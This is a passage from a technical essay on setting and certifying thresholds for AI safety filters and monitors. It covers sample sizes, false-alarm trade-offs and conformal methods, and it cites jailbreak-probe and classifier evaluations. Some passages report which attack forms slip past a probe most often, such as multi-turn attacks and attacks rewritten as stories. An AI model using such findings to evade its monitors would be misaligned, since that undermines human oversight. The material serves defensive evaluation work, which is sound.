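Kramár and colleagues' largest set of attacks contains 17,108 jailbreak attempts, of which the probe they selected for further work missed 2.4%. The upper bound on its miss rate would be 2.6% if the attempts were independent. But they were made by applying a list of jailbreak techniques to a much smaller set of harmful prompts, so many are variants of one another and the bound is too low.

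Some companies give only part of what the calculation needs. Anthropic built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to spot conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of concerning test prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It described the test set as "hundreds" of synthetic prompts, and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number at more than 300.

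We can estimate the missing counts from these rates. Every error was a miss, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong are the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed. Harmful prompts therefore made up about 73% (3.8/5.2) of the test. The smallest test with more than 300 prompts that fits both percentages has about 230 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 12. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 8.3%, so the test would support α = 10% but not α = 5%.

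By the same reasoning, no false alarms on about 86 benign prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.4%. In use, the classifier flagged legitimate conversations about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news, although Anthropic had taken the test result to suggest that it would not flag legitimate discussions. Another reason to treat both bounds as optimistic is that they hold only if nobody has adjusted the classifier in response to its test cases, and Anthropic describes several rounds of testing it, getting feedback from the agency and refining it.

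An upper limit on a filter's miss rate can't be calculated without knowing how many harmful examples it was tested on. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent reports on a monitor that separates dangerous biological content from other biology. The monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples, but the system card does not say how many of those examples were dangerous, which would add only one number to the table. If there were 100, the miss rate could be as high as 23%, and if there were 1,000, about 18%. A monitor of this kind could be good enough as one layer among several, but readers cannot tell how precise the 83.8% figure is.

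### The false alarms that a strict limit causes

Collecting more examples lets an operator certify a lower α. It does not make a low α affordable. On the bell curves, with a threshold at exactly the permitted miss rate, the false alarm rates are:

| Miss rate | Harmful mean 2 above harmless | Harmful mean 4 above harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 18% |

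Both columns are realistic. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. Two bell curves 4.1 standard deviations apart would produce those rates. It flagged 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions, which resemble attacks much more closely than ordinary prompts do, and the equivalent distance for those is only 2.4.

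The service from the first section produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. If its scoring model achieves a separation of 4, tightening the miss-rate limit from 1% to 0.1% stops nine more harmful outputs a day and blocks about 1.3 million more harmless ones, or roughly 150,000 for each additional harmful output stopped. Some operators might accept that for instructions that could help someone cause mass casualties, but nobody would accept it for insults.

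Companies with large consumer products tolerate far fewer false alarms than in any row of the table except possibly the first. Anthropic's newer filter, for example, flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial (a "shadow deployment"). At that false alarm rate, a filter with a separation of 4 would miss 24% of harmful outputs. Achieving a 1% miss rate as well would require the two curves to be 5.6 standard deviations apart. Kramár and colleagues also favour fewer false alarms. They chose their probes' thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of errors in which the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss rate, because real attacks are very rare.

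A chain of filters reduces the conflict, because a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a second, more accurate one. They set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming (attempts by testers to break the system). With a separation of 4, a first stage that escalates 10% of harmless traffic misses only 0.3% of harmful outputs, so a Neyman-Pearson limit is practical there. The chain still misses any harmful output that the second stage wrongly clears, so a guarantee for the first stage doesn't limit the total miss rate.

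### What a small sample adds to the price

A small calibration set pushes the threshold lower than α itself requires, which causes more false alarms. The average true miss rate is r/(n + 1), or 1/(n + 1) with the minimum number of examples. For α = 1% and n = 299, that is 0.33%, a third of the miss rate the operator was willing to accept. The table shows the false alarm rate at the average miss rate for α = 1% and δ = 5%.

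| Calibration examples | Rank r | Average miss rate | False alarms, means 2 apart | False alarms, means 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1 | 0.33% | 76% | 9.9% |
| 473 | 2 | 0.42% | 74% | 8.6% |
| 1,049 | 6 | 0.57% | 70% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 84 | 0.84% | 65% | 5.4% |
| No limit | – | 1% | 63% | 4.7% |

When the scoring model is good, the minimum sample roughly doubles the false alarm rate compared with unlimited data. About a thousand examples recover half of that loss. Beyond this the returns fall off, because the gap between the average miss rate and α shrinks only with the square root of the sample. At δ = 5% the average miss rate is roughly

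$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{n\alpha}}\right)$$

once nα is large, so bringing it within 10% of α takes about 27,000 examples when α = 1%. Few operators will have that many independent examples of serious harm, which are laborious to find and label.

With the minimum sample, the false alarm rate can be far from its average. With 59 examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the lowest of the 59 scores, which varies a great deal from one sample to the next. On the bell curves with means 2 apart, the middle 90% of possible calibration sets give false alarm rates from 36% to 87%. Two teams with the same scoring model, the same α and equally good data could both have valid guarantees but end up with one filter that people would tolerate and another that blocks almost everything.

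### NP-ROC bands

Operators who have no particular α in mind need to see the false alarm rate that each value would bring before they choose. They usually use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a filter's two error rates against each other for every threshold. An ordinary ROC curve shows errors measured on a sample, so the true miss rate at a chosen point may be higher than the curve shows. Tong and colleagues therefore designed a version called NP-ROC bands, which shows guaranteed limits on the error rates.

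The band plots the share of harmless outputs that the filter lets through against α, the limit on the miss rate that the operator can certify with probability 1 − δ. To draw it, the operator takes each held-out harmful score in turn as a threshold. For the r-th smallest score, the horizontal position is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the miss rate given r − 1 misses. The operator also holds out half of the harmless examples and uses them to compute an upper and a lower bound on the share passed. Each threshold gives a vertical line between these two bounds, and joining the ends of the lines produces the band. At any given α, the true share of harmless outputs passed lies within the band with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The band's left edge is $1-\delta^{1/n}$, the strictest limit that n held-out harmful examples can certify.

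Tong and colleagues use the bands to compare two simulated methods, each of which scores items by one measurement. On both measurements, the protected class is centred on 0 and the unprotected class on 1. The two classes have the same spread on the first measurement, but the unprotected class is far more spread out on the second. With 1,000 data points, the bands favour the second method when the limit α is below 5%. The formulas for the curves show that the second method raises fewer false alarms when α is below 16%, and the first raises fewer when α is above it. A buyer therefore cannot tell which model is better at a strict limit from a single summary of the whole ROC curve, such as the area under it.

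In the same simulation, limited data raises the α a user has to accept. According to the first method's band, a user who wants false alarms on at most half of the unprotected class should accept an α above 20%. With perfect knowledge of the two classes, 16% would be enough.

They then turned to a case with very few protected examples. The Early Warning Project collects historical data from around the world to assess the risk of mass atrocities. Of 6,365 usable observations, only 60 preceded the start of a state-led mass killing in the following year, and missing one of those is the error to limit. Tong and colleagues compared three scoring methods on 32 variables, and a random forest performed best. Based on its band, α = 20% with 90% confidence seems reasonable for political scientists who can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations, or about 2,500 false alarms.

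The 20% limit looks weak because holding out half of the 60 protected cases leaves only 30 for setting the threshold. With 30 cases and 90% confidence, the strictest limit that can be certified is 7.4%, and this requires setting the threshold at the lowest score. At α = 20%, the rule allows the third-lowest score (r = 3), so the filter misses two of the 30 cases. Its average true miss rate is 3/31, or 9.7%, about half of the stated limit. Certifying 5% would take 45 of the 60 cases and leave 15 for training, which would weaken the scoring model. Certifying 1% would take 230 cases. Even these figures are optimistic because they assume independent cases, and observations from 50 years must include the same countries many times and can hardly be independent.

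### A separate guarantee for each kind of harm

A limit on the overall miss rate does not guarantee the same limit for each category. If 1% of harmful outputs concern biological weapons, a filter can miss all of them and still have an overall miss rate of 1%. Real filters' miss rates vary enough between categories for this to matter. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3% of attacks buried in very long prompts, 9% of short attacks, 26% of those spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those rewritten as stories. Its overall miss rate could be almost anywhere between 3% and 42%, depending on how common each form of attack is.

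The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each category on its own examples, so each category needs the full minimum number. Ten categories at α = 1% and δ = 5% need 2,990 held-out examples instead of 299. An operator could also set different limits for different categories, such as a 5% miss rate for harassment, which needs 59 examples, and 0.1% for biological weapons, which needs 2,995. The categories that deserve the strictest limits tend to have the fewest real examples.

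When an operator scores ten categories with one model, calibrates a threshold for each, and applies the lowest threshold to all of them, all ten miss-rate limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If each calibrated threshold has a 5% chance of being too high, the chance that any limit fails is therefore still at most 5%. This is because one category truly requires the lowest threshold, and any threshold low enough for that category is low enough for the others. The shared threshold is never higher than the one calibrated for that category, which is too high with probability at most δ.

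If each category has its own scoring model and threshold, this argument fails, because each threshold can separately exceed the maximum miss rate α. A simple fix is to divide δ by the number of categories. With ten categories and an overall δ of 5%, each gets 0.5%, and the minimum at α = 1% rises from 299 to 528 harmful examples per category, or 5,280 in all.

The shared threshold raises false alarms because the hardest category to detect determines how strictly the filter treats everything else. Splitting the sample by category also adds false alarms, even when all categories are equally easy to detect. Suppose ten categories with 299 examples each have identical score distributions. The shared threshold is then the lowest of 2,990 scores, and on the bell curves with means 2 apart, the false alarm rate at the average miss rate is 92%. Pooling the same examples to enforce a single 1% limit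 on the overall miss rate would put the threshold at the 21st lowest score and reduce the false alarm rate to 68%.

When categories differ in severity, an operator can limit how often the filter rates an output too low, using a method like the one in the *HNPclassifier* package. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed that method in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*. Their data covered gene activity in 864 people who were severely ill, moderately ill or healthy. The method limits the probability of rating a severe patient as moderate or healthy and the probability of rating a moderate patient as healthy, with a separate α and δ for each limit.

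The method first checks whether the score for "severe" reaches the first threshold. If it doesn't, the method checks the score for "moderate" against the second. The ordinary rank rule sets the first threshold from held-out severe examples. The second can be less strict than that rule suggests, because a moderate case already rated severe can no longer be rated too low. If the first check catches 40% of moderate examples, the second can miss up to 5%/0.6, or 8.3%, of the rest and keep the total miss rate at 5%. Wang and colleagues use a slightly stricter limit, since the 40% is itself an estimate from a sample.

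Lowering the first threshold further than necessary moves still more moderate cases into the severe group, which relaxes the second threshold and can reduce the number of healthy people rated as ill. Because the best combination of thresholds isn't obvious in advance, the method tries many that satisfy the limits and keeps the one with the fewest remaining errors on another held-out sample. *HNPclassifier* automates this search and extends the tests to data with more than three classes.

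This search also needs at least log δ/log(1 − α) examples from each limited class to set its threshold. The method splits each middle class into three parts, one to train the scoring model, one to set the threshold and one to measure the remaining errors. If an operator splits every class equally and wants α = 1% for severe outputs and α = 5% for moderate ones, both with δ = 5%, they need at least 598 severe and 177 moderate examples. Each limit then holds with probability 95%, and both hold together with probability at least 90%.

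## What the split costs the scoring model, and attempts to avoid it

The rank rule needs harmful examples that the scoring model has never seen, so the operator must hold some out of training. A model trained on fewer examples tends to rank outputs worse and so raise more false alarms. Statisticians have looked for better ways to divide the examples and for ways to use the same examples for both training and the rank rule. Reusing examples requires strong assumptions or far more data, or else gives a weaker guarantee.

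### Why the examples must be unseen

Training adjusts a model until its scores fit the labels of the training examples. In the process, the model learns what harmful outputs have in common, but it also fits quirks of the particular examples. A harmful example used in training therefore tends to score higher than a new harmful output of the same kind. A threshold set from these training scores is too high, so too many new harmful outputs score below it and pass the filter.

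A linear discriminant, one of the simplest scoring models, shows how large the effect can be. It scores each output with a weighted sum of numbers called features, such as a language model's internal activations. The weights depend on the difference between the average harmful example and the average harmless one. Suppose there are 500 features, all following bell curves, and the best possible weights would put the two classes 2 standard deviations apart. The operator has unlimited harmless examples and trains on 1,000 harmful ones.

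Each harmful training example shifts the harmful average, and therefore the weights, slightly towards itself, which raises its own score. Harmful training examples score on average 2.12 standard deviations above the harmless average, but new harmful outputs score only 1.89 above it. If the operator applies the rank rule to the training scores, with α = δ = 5%, the threshold is the 39th smallest score, and the filter misses about 6.3% of new harmful outputs. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is then about 95%, not the 4.3% that the rule should give. With 5,000 features, the filter would miss about 46% of new harmful outputs.

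An operator also loses the guarantee by setting the threshold on held-out examples and then retraining the model on all the data to avoid wasting any, because the retrained model gives different scores.

All the harmless examples can go into training, as in the umbrella algorithm, unless the operator wants to hold some out to estimate the false alarm rate fairly.

### Guard models that have seen the benchmark

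An operator who downloads a ready-made guard model may not know what its developer trained it on. If the training data included a public safety benchmark, an operator who calibrates on that benchmark repeats the mistake of calibrating on training data, even without having trained the model.

Suppose the guard has memorised some of the 1,000 calibration examples and gives them scores near 1. None of these will be among the 39 lowest scores, so the threshold is the 39th smallest score among the rest. If the guard has memorised 200, the chance of a true miss rate above 5% rises from 4.3% to about 41%. If it has memorised 500, the true miss rate averages 7.8% and almost certainly exceeds the 5% limit.

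Leakage is usually partial. A guard's underlying language model may have been trained on the benchmark's text without its labels, or the developer may have trained the guard on rewordings of the same prompts. Either violates the independence that the proof requires, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing the training data.

The safest calibration examples are those created after the developer collected the guard's training data. An operator can also write new examples of the same kinds as the benchmark's and compare the guard's scores on the two sets. If the benchmark examples score clearly higher, the guard has probably seen them. Similar scores are weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the threshold depends on the lowest few percent of scores, and a small comparison includes few examples in that range.

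### Dividing 1,000 harmful examples

More training examples improve the ranking, and more calibration examples allow a threshold whose miss rate is closer to the permitted maximum. The table shows this trade-off for the linear discriminant above, with 500 features, 1,000 harmful examples in total and α = δ = 5%. The fourth column gives the false alarm rate if the model kept its best possible separation of 2 regardless of how many examples it trained on. The last column also accounts for the separation lost by training on fewer examples.

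| Held out | Used for training | Average miss rate | False alarms, ideal model | False alarms, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 941 | 1.7% | 55% | 60% |
| 124 | 876 | 2.4% | 49% | 54% |
| 250 | 750 | 2.8% | 47% | 52% |
| 500 | 500 | 3.4% | 43% | 51% |
| 800 | 200 | 3.7% | 41% | 58% |

Holding out anywhere from 250 to 500 examples gives nearly the same result. The extremes are worse, because the threshold depends on a single score when very few examples are held out, and the model has too little to learn from when very many are. With 5,000 features, each training example helps the model more, so the best number to hold out drops to between about 124 and 250.

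The usual default is an even split, which Tong, Feng and Li adopted for the umbrella algorithm without trying to optimise it. In their 2020 paper on small samples, Tong and colleagues proposed choosing the split from the data. Their procedure tries nine training shares, from 10% to 90% of the protected examples. For each share, it trains a classifier on those examples and four fifths of the unprotected class, then sets the threshold on the remaining protected examples. It measures the false alarm rate on the held-out fifth, repeats this with each of the other fifths held out in turn, and averages the results. It then selects the share with the lowest average.

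In simulations with 100 to 500 protected examples, choosing the split did clearly better than an even split when data were scarce, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. The best training share tended to rise with the number of protected examples, because setting the threshold takes a larger share of a small sample. Choosing the split also reduced false alarms much more than adding a majority vote over 11 random splits did. On the neuroblastoma data, the best training share for a sparse linear discriminant (one that uses only some of the features) was 40%, or about 49 of the 123 high-risk patients.

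Tong and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the procedure. It uses all the protected examples to choose a split, including those that will set the final threshold, and it selects for few false alarms. A split chosen this way is more likely to have a threshold that is too high. They respond by choosing the share on one dataset and keeping it fixed for all others, which preserves the guarantee for those others. But an operator usually has only one dataset and needs the guarantee to hold for it. The simulations do not show whether the harm is small, because they measured only the unprotected error and applied each chosen share across 1,000 datasets.

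An operator can avoid the problem by choosing the share on an older dataset, or on a pilot sample that is then used only for training. The procedure may still be impractical for a large guard model, because testing nine shares with five folds each takes 45 training runs.

Work on the hierarchical method for COVID-19 severity suggests a simpler rule of thumb, which is to make the threshold set about twice the minimum size. Wang and colleagues tried several splits of simulated data with 500 examples per class and α = δ = 5%, and saw little difference in the results once the threshold set reached that size, or roughly 118 examples. The table above shows a roughly similar pattern. Going from 59 to 124 held-out examples lowers the false alarm rate by 6 percentage points, and going on to 500 lowers it by only 3 more.

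### When the guard model is frozen

Everything so far assumes that the operator trains the scoring model from scratch. Many operators instead use an existing guard model without changing its weights. They need no training examples, so they can put all 1,000 harmful examples into the calibration set without weakening the model. For a guard with a separation of 2, the false alarm rate is then about 41%.

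The trade-off returns if the operator fine-tunes the guard, which means training it further on local examples. Harmful examples used for fine-tuning are not available for calibration. The guard keeps what it learned before, so an operator who holds examples back for calibration gives up only the improvement they would have added. Under the bell curves, if the operator fine-tunes on 500 examples and calibrates on the other 500, the separation has to rise from 2 to just over 2.06 to match the frozen guard's false alarm rate. If the operator fine-tunes on 941 and calibrates on 59, the separation has to reach about 2.37.

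An even split therefore sets a low bar, much lower than calibrating on the minimum number of examples does. An operator who updates a guard regularly can also use the calibration set for one version as training data for the next, as long as they collect a new calibration set each time.

### Thresholds calculated from bell curves

When a sample is too small for the rank rule, Tong and colleagues calculate the threshold by assuming that the data follow bell curves, but their method still splits the protected examples.

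Under this assumption, the ideal threshold lies a fixed number of standard deviations below the average harmful score (1.64 for α = 5%). Neither the average nor the standard deviation is known exactly, so the method replaces both with cautious bounds. For the average, it uses a lower confidence limit computed from the held-out scores. For the standard deviation, it uses the largest spread of the features in any direction, corrected upward for sampling error. This bound is often far larger than the spread of the scores themselves, so the threshold can end up much too low.

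Simulations with up to 3,000 features show how much the split can weaken the scoring model. The data followed the assumed bell curves, both methods used the same sparse linear discriminant, and δ was 10%.

| Features | Protected examples | α | False alarms, rank rule | False alarms, calculated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 10% | 19% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 300 | 10% | 25% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 400 | 20% | 33% | 75% |

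The calculated threshold exceeded its limit in 0.1% of the datasets in the first setting and in none in the other two, although δ allowed 10%. The method was therefore much stricter than the user had asked for, which caused more false alarms.

The calculated threshold is more useful where the rank rule cannot run. Tong and colleagues applied both methods to gene activity from 118 breast cancer patients. After setting aside a test group and splitting the rest, they had about 25 protected cases for setting the threshold, too few for the rank rule at any limit of 8% or below. The calculated threshold worked at a 5% limit, with false alarms on 66% of the other class. At 10%, where both methods worked, the false alarm rate was 52% with the calculated threshold and 45% with the rank rule. Tong and colleagues recommend the rank rule whenever there are enough examples and the score depends on more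 than a few features.

### A classifier that does not split

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2022) went further in *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers*, using every example both to train the model and to set the threshold. They argue that the umbrella algorithm is unlikely to work this way, because it accepts any scoring model and nobody can describe in general how a model's scores depend on its training data. But for a linear discriminant with normally distributed features, they could calculate this dependence and subtract it.

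With harmful outputs as the protected class, their threshold is

$$t = \bar{s} - \frac{p}{n_{\text{harm}}(1-p/n)} - \frac{z_\alpha\,\hat\sigma}{1-p/n} - \text{margin}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score of the harmful training examples, $p$ is the number of features, $n_{\text{harm}}$ is the number of harmful examples and $n$ is the number of examples of both classes. The term after $\bar{s}$ corrects for the model scoring the harmful examples it was trained on as more harmful than new ones. In the next term, $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of the scores, $z_\alpha$ is 1.64 for α = 5%, and dividing by $1-p/n$ corrects for the spread looking too small on the training data. The margin covers the remaining random error and grows as δ shrinks.

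Avoiding the split helps a lot when data are scarce. One simulation had 50 examples of each class, three features, α = 5% and δ = 10%. The rank rule would need 45 of the 50 protected examples for the threshold, leaving five for training. The non-splitting classifier had a false alarm rate of 45%, compared with 76% for the earlier bell-curve method, which splits. Their average protected errors were 3.1% and 0.4%, respectively.

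The guarantee is approximate. Wang and colleagues prove that the chance of exceeding α is at most δ plus terms that vanish as the sample grows, but the size of those terms depends on unknown constants. In their simulations, the classifier exceeded its limit at a rate of about δ. A simplified version without the corrections for the number of features exceeded it more often. With 125 examples per class and α = 10%, the simplified version's average protected error went above the limit once there were about 20 features.

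They also tested the method on the lung cancer data with 31 mesothelioma patients, using α = 1% and δ = 5%. They first kept only the 40 gene measurements that differed most between the two cancers, a step the theorem does not cover. Over 100 random divisions into training and test patients, the classifier missed 0.3% of mesotheliomas on average and wrongly flagged 10% of the other cancers. The earlier bell-curve method flagged every patient. The 10% false alarm rate is impressive for a 1% limit and so few cases. But each test group held only about nine mesotheliomas, and a classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all nine 63% of the time.

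On a second cancer dataset, the measured error exceeded 1% in 15% of the divisions, three times the permitted share. This is also weak evidence, because each test group contained only about 25 protected cases and a single miss put the measured error above 1%. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would miss at least one case in 22% of such groups.

In Wang and colleagues' simulations with data that did not follow bell curves, their classifier still outperformed the other methods when there were few protected examples. As that number grew, most methods that used the rank rule overtook it.

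The method is of little use for a large guard model, because such a model is not a linear discriminant. It could suit a small linear probe that uses a few dozen summary features from a frozen model, though the earlier objection to assuming a bell curve in small samples would still apply.

### Letting examples take turns

Cross-validation is another possible way to use every harmful example for both training and setting the threshold, without assuming bell curves. The operator divides the examples into, say, five folds and trains five scoring models, each on four folds. Every example then has a score from a model that did not train on it. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) examines whether four such schemes from conformal prediction keep a high-probability guarantee. Its theorems concern intervals around numerical predictions,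 where an interval that fails to contain the true value corresponds to a missed harmful output.

| Scheme | How it uses the examples | High-probability guarantee without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Trains on some, calibrates on the others | Yes, close to α |
| CV+ | Trains one model per fold, each without that fold | Yes, close to 2α if the folds are large |
| Jackknife+ | Trains one model per example, each without that example | No |
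| Full conformal | Retrains with each new case included | No |

Vovk proved the result for a single split in 2012. With n held-out examples, the true miss rate is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the same guarantee as the rank rule's in a looser form. With 1,000 held-out examples and δ = 5%, the square root is 3.9 percentage points, so an operator who relied on this formula would have to aim for 1.1% to be sure of 5%. The threshold would then be the 11th smallest score instead of the 39th.

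CV+ keeps a guarantee because, within each fold, the examples are unseen by that fold's model. Their scores are therefore independent once the model is fixed, just as in a single split. A filter built this way scores each new output with all the models. For each model, it computes the share of the corresponding fold that scores no higher than the new output, and it lets the output through if the average of these shares is at most α. Averaging is what doubles the limit, since a harmful output can look harmless on average without looking harmless to every model. For K folds of m examples each, the miss rate is at most

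$$2\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For five folds of 200 examples and δ = 5%, the square root alone is 21 percentage points, which makes the guarantee worthless for a safety filter. Bian and Barber note that CV+ usually stays near α in practice, but an operator who wants a certificate cannot use that.

Exact binomial calculations help, but not enough. If the operator gives each of the five models its own threshold and takes a majority vote, a miss-rate limit of 3% and δ = 1% for each model keep the vote's miss rate within 5% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for repeated splits. With 200 examples per fold, the rank rule must then use the lowest score in each fold. With the 500-feature linear discriminant, each model would block about 76% of harmless outputs, compared with 51% for a plain half-and-half split.

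Jackknife+ applies the same idea but leaves out only one example at a time. Full conformal prediction trains on all the examples. To judge a new output, it adds that output to the training data as if it were harmful, retrains the model and compares the output's score with those of the other harmful examples. Retraining for every output would be impractical for a service that produces 10 million a day. Both methods still limit the error on average (to α for full conformal prediction and 2α for jackknife+), but Bian and Barber prove that neither provides a high-probability guarantee for every training method.

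The reason is that the examples no longer provide independent checks. In jackknife+, each example helps train the models that score all the others, so the checks can all go wrong together. Bian and Barber construct a case where this happens, which can be adapted to filters. Suppose every output has a position on a clock dial. A contrived training method adds up the positions of its training examples and the output it is scoring, and gives a high score only if the total lands in a zone covering a share α of the dial. When the method scores a left-out example, the total covers the whole dataset, so it is the same for every example. With probability close to α, this total lands in the zone and all the left-out examples score high. The filter then looks excellent but misses almost every new harmful output. Otherwise, all the left-out examples score low and the filter misses almost nothing. The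 average miss rate is about α, as guaranteed, but roughly one operator in 1/α gets a useless filter.

No one would train a guard model this way, and at α = 5% the proof applies only with more than 7,000 examples. But Bian and Barber also found failures with ordinary linear regression when the number of features was close to the number of examples. A few examples can then change the fitted model a great deal.

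Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, show that the guarantee holds again if the training method lacks such sensitivity. They call a training method stable if adding m more examples barely changes its predictions on average. For a stable method, both jackknife+ and full conformal prediction keep the error close to α with high probability if the user widens the prediction intervals slightly. For a filter, that would mean lowering the threshold a little.

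The result helps little with 1,000 examples. Even if another 1,000 would not change the model at all, the bound allows the miss rate to exceed α by about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence. Operators also have no good way to check the stability assumption. Some methods, such as ridge regression, are stable by design, but Liang and Barber cite a proof that no test can usefully certify stability from data without further assumptions.

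Stability on this scale would also leave little reason to avoid splitting. If several hundred extra harmful examples barely change the scoring model, the operator can hold them out, use the exact rank rule, and still have a model that ranks almost as well.

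## Average guarantees, and outputs checked while they are being written

An operator with 150 held-out harmful examples cannot certify a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence, because that takes at least 299 examples. The average guarantee takes 99, but it limits the miss rate only on average over possible calibration sets, so many individual filters miss more than 1%.

### Conformal risk control

The standard method for average guarantees comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. For a safety filter, it picks the highest threshold at which

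$$\frac{n}{n+1}\times\text{observed miss rate}+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where the observed miss rate is the share of the n calibration examples that the filter misses. The left side equals (misses + 1)/(n + 1). In effect, the rule adds one imaginary harmful example and counts it as a miss.

A filter with its threshold at the r-th smallest calibration score has an average miss rate of r/(n + 1), the mean of the Beta distribution that the rank rule uses. The filter misses r − 1 calibration examples, so r/(n + 1) is also the quantity that conformal risk control keeps at or below α.

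With no misses in the calibration set, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so the set needs at least 1/α − 1 examples. That is 19 examples for α = 5% and 99 for α = 1%. The high-probability guarantee at δ = 5% needs at least 59 and 299, respectively.

The saving has a price. With 99 examples the threshold is the lowest score, so the true miss rate exceeds 1% with probability $0.99^{99}$, or 37%. More examples do not bring it down, as the table for α = 1% shows:

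| Calibration examples | Misses allowed | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% | Miss rate exceeded in 5% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 2.1% |
| 999 | 9 | 46% | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 49% | 1.2% |

Conformal risk control sets the average miss rate close to the limit, so the true miss rate exceeds the limit about half the time, though by less as the sample grows. With a large sample, the method hardly differs from matching the observed miss rate to α. Given 1,000 examples and α = 5%, matching uses the 51st smallest score as the threshold and conformal risk control uses the 50th, which lowers the chance of exceeding the limit only from 54% to 48%.

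Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, measured how often this happens on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them. They set a limit on the share of a photograph's objects that a model fails to list. Conformal risk control exceeded that limit in 43.76% of 10,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images.

In return, the operator gets fewer false alarms. With 299 examples and α = 1%, the average rule sets the threshold at the third-lowest score, while the high-probability rule must use the lowest. On the bell curves with means 4 apart, the false alarm rate at each rule's average miss rate is 4.7% for the average rule and 9.9% for the high-probability rule.

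An operator with fewer than 99 examples can still keep the average guarantee at α = 1% by randomly blocking everything some of the time. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) apply the average guarantee to warning systems for drivers and robots. They prove that any rule that meets the guarantee using only the ranking of scores must flag at least 1 − (n + 1)α of harmless cases, where n is the number of examples. With 50 examples and α = 1%, that is 49%.

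The average guarantee also tolerates some dependence between examples. It requires only that every order of the calibration examples and a new harmful output be equally likely. The new output then has probability r/(n + 1) of landing in one of the lowest r places, where the filter misses it. Near-copies can break even this condition, but they weaken the average guarantee less. In the earlier example, the 1,000 calibration examples were 100 attacks in 10 versions with identical scores. The 50th smallest score is then the 5th smallest of 100 independent ones, and the average miss rate is 5/101, still just under 5%. With too few distinct attacks, the average guarantee fails too. At α = 1%, 50 attacks in 10 versions each give an average miss rate of 2%.

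Conformal risk control also handles losses that are not yes-or-no, such as the share of a document's harmful passages that a filter leaves in. It requires the loss to be monotone, meaning that lowering the threshold never increases it. The miss rate satisfies this, but the false acceptance rate may not, since a stricter filter can remove harmless outputs and leave a higher harmful share among the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which their rule lets the average loss come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. Monotone losses make the rule stable, roughly meaning that one more example cannot make the chosen threshold look much worse, and stability then gives the guarantee. Other stable rules can therefore have a guarantee without a monotone loss.

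### Risk-controlling prediction sets

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the high-probability counterpart, the "risk-controlling prediction set". The name comes from models that return a set of labels, such as all the diagnoses a doctor should not yet rule out. For a filter, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at every threshold, then picks the highest threshold such that the bound is below α at that threshold and at every lower one.

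The method can search over many thresholds without correcting for multiple tests, because the miss rate can only rise with the threshold. The method goes above the threshold where the true miss rate equals α only if the bound at that one threshold is wrongly below α, which happens with probability at most δ.

The method works with any valid upper bound. For losses between 0 and 1, one option is the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound. Suppose the filter misses k of n examples. The bound rules out a true miss rate R when the smaller of these two numbers is below δ:

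$$e^{-n\,h(k/n,\,R)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad e\cdot P(\text{Binomial}(n,R)\le k),$$

where $h(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. The second is the binomial probability behind the rank rule, multiplied by e (about 2.72) so that it also covers losses between 0 and 1. Misses are yes-or-no, so a filter has no need of that factor. Bates and colleagues say that the exact binomial bound should always be used in this case, and with it their method becomes the rank rule.

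The two bounds differ little for filters. With no misses, the first expression reduces to $(1-R)^n$, so both bounds need 299 examples at α = 1% and δ = 5%. If the filter misses one example, the exact bound needs 473 examples and Hoeffding-Bentkus needs 573. With 1,000 examples and α = 5%, the exact bound allows 38 misses and Hoeffding-Bentkus allows 35. On the bell curves with means 2 apart, the false alarm rate is 41% with the exact bound and 42% with Hoeffding-Bentkus.

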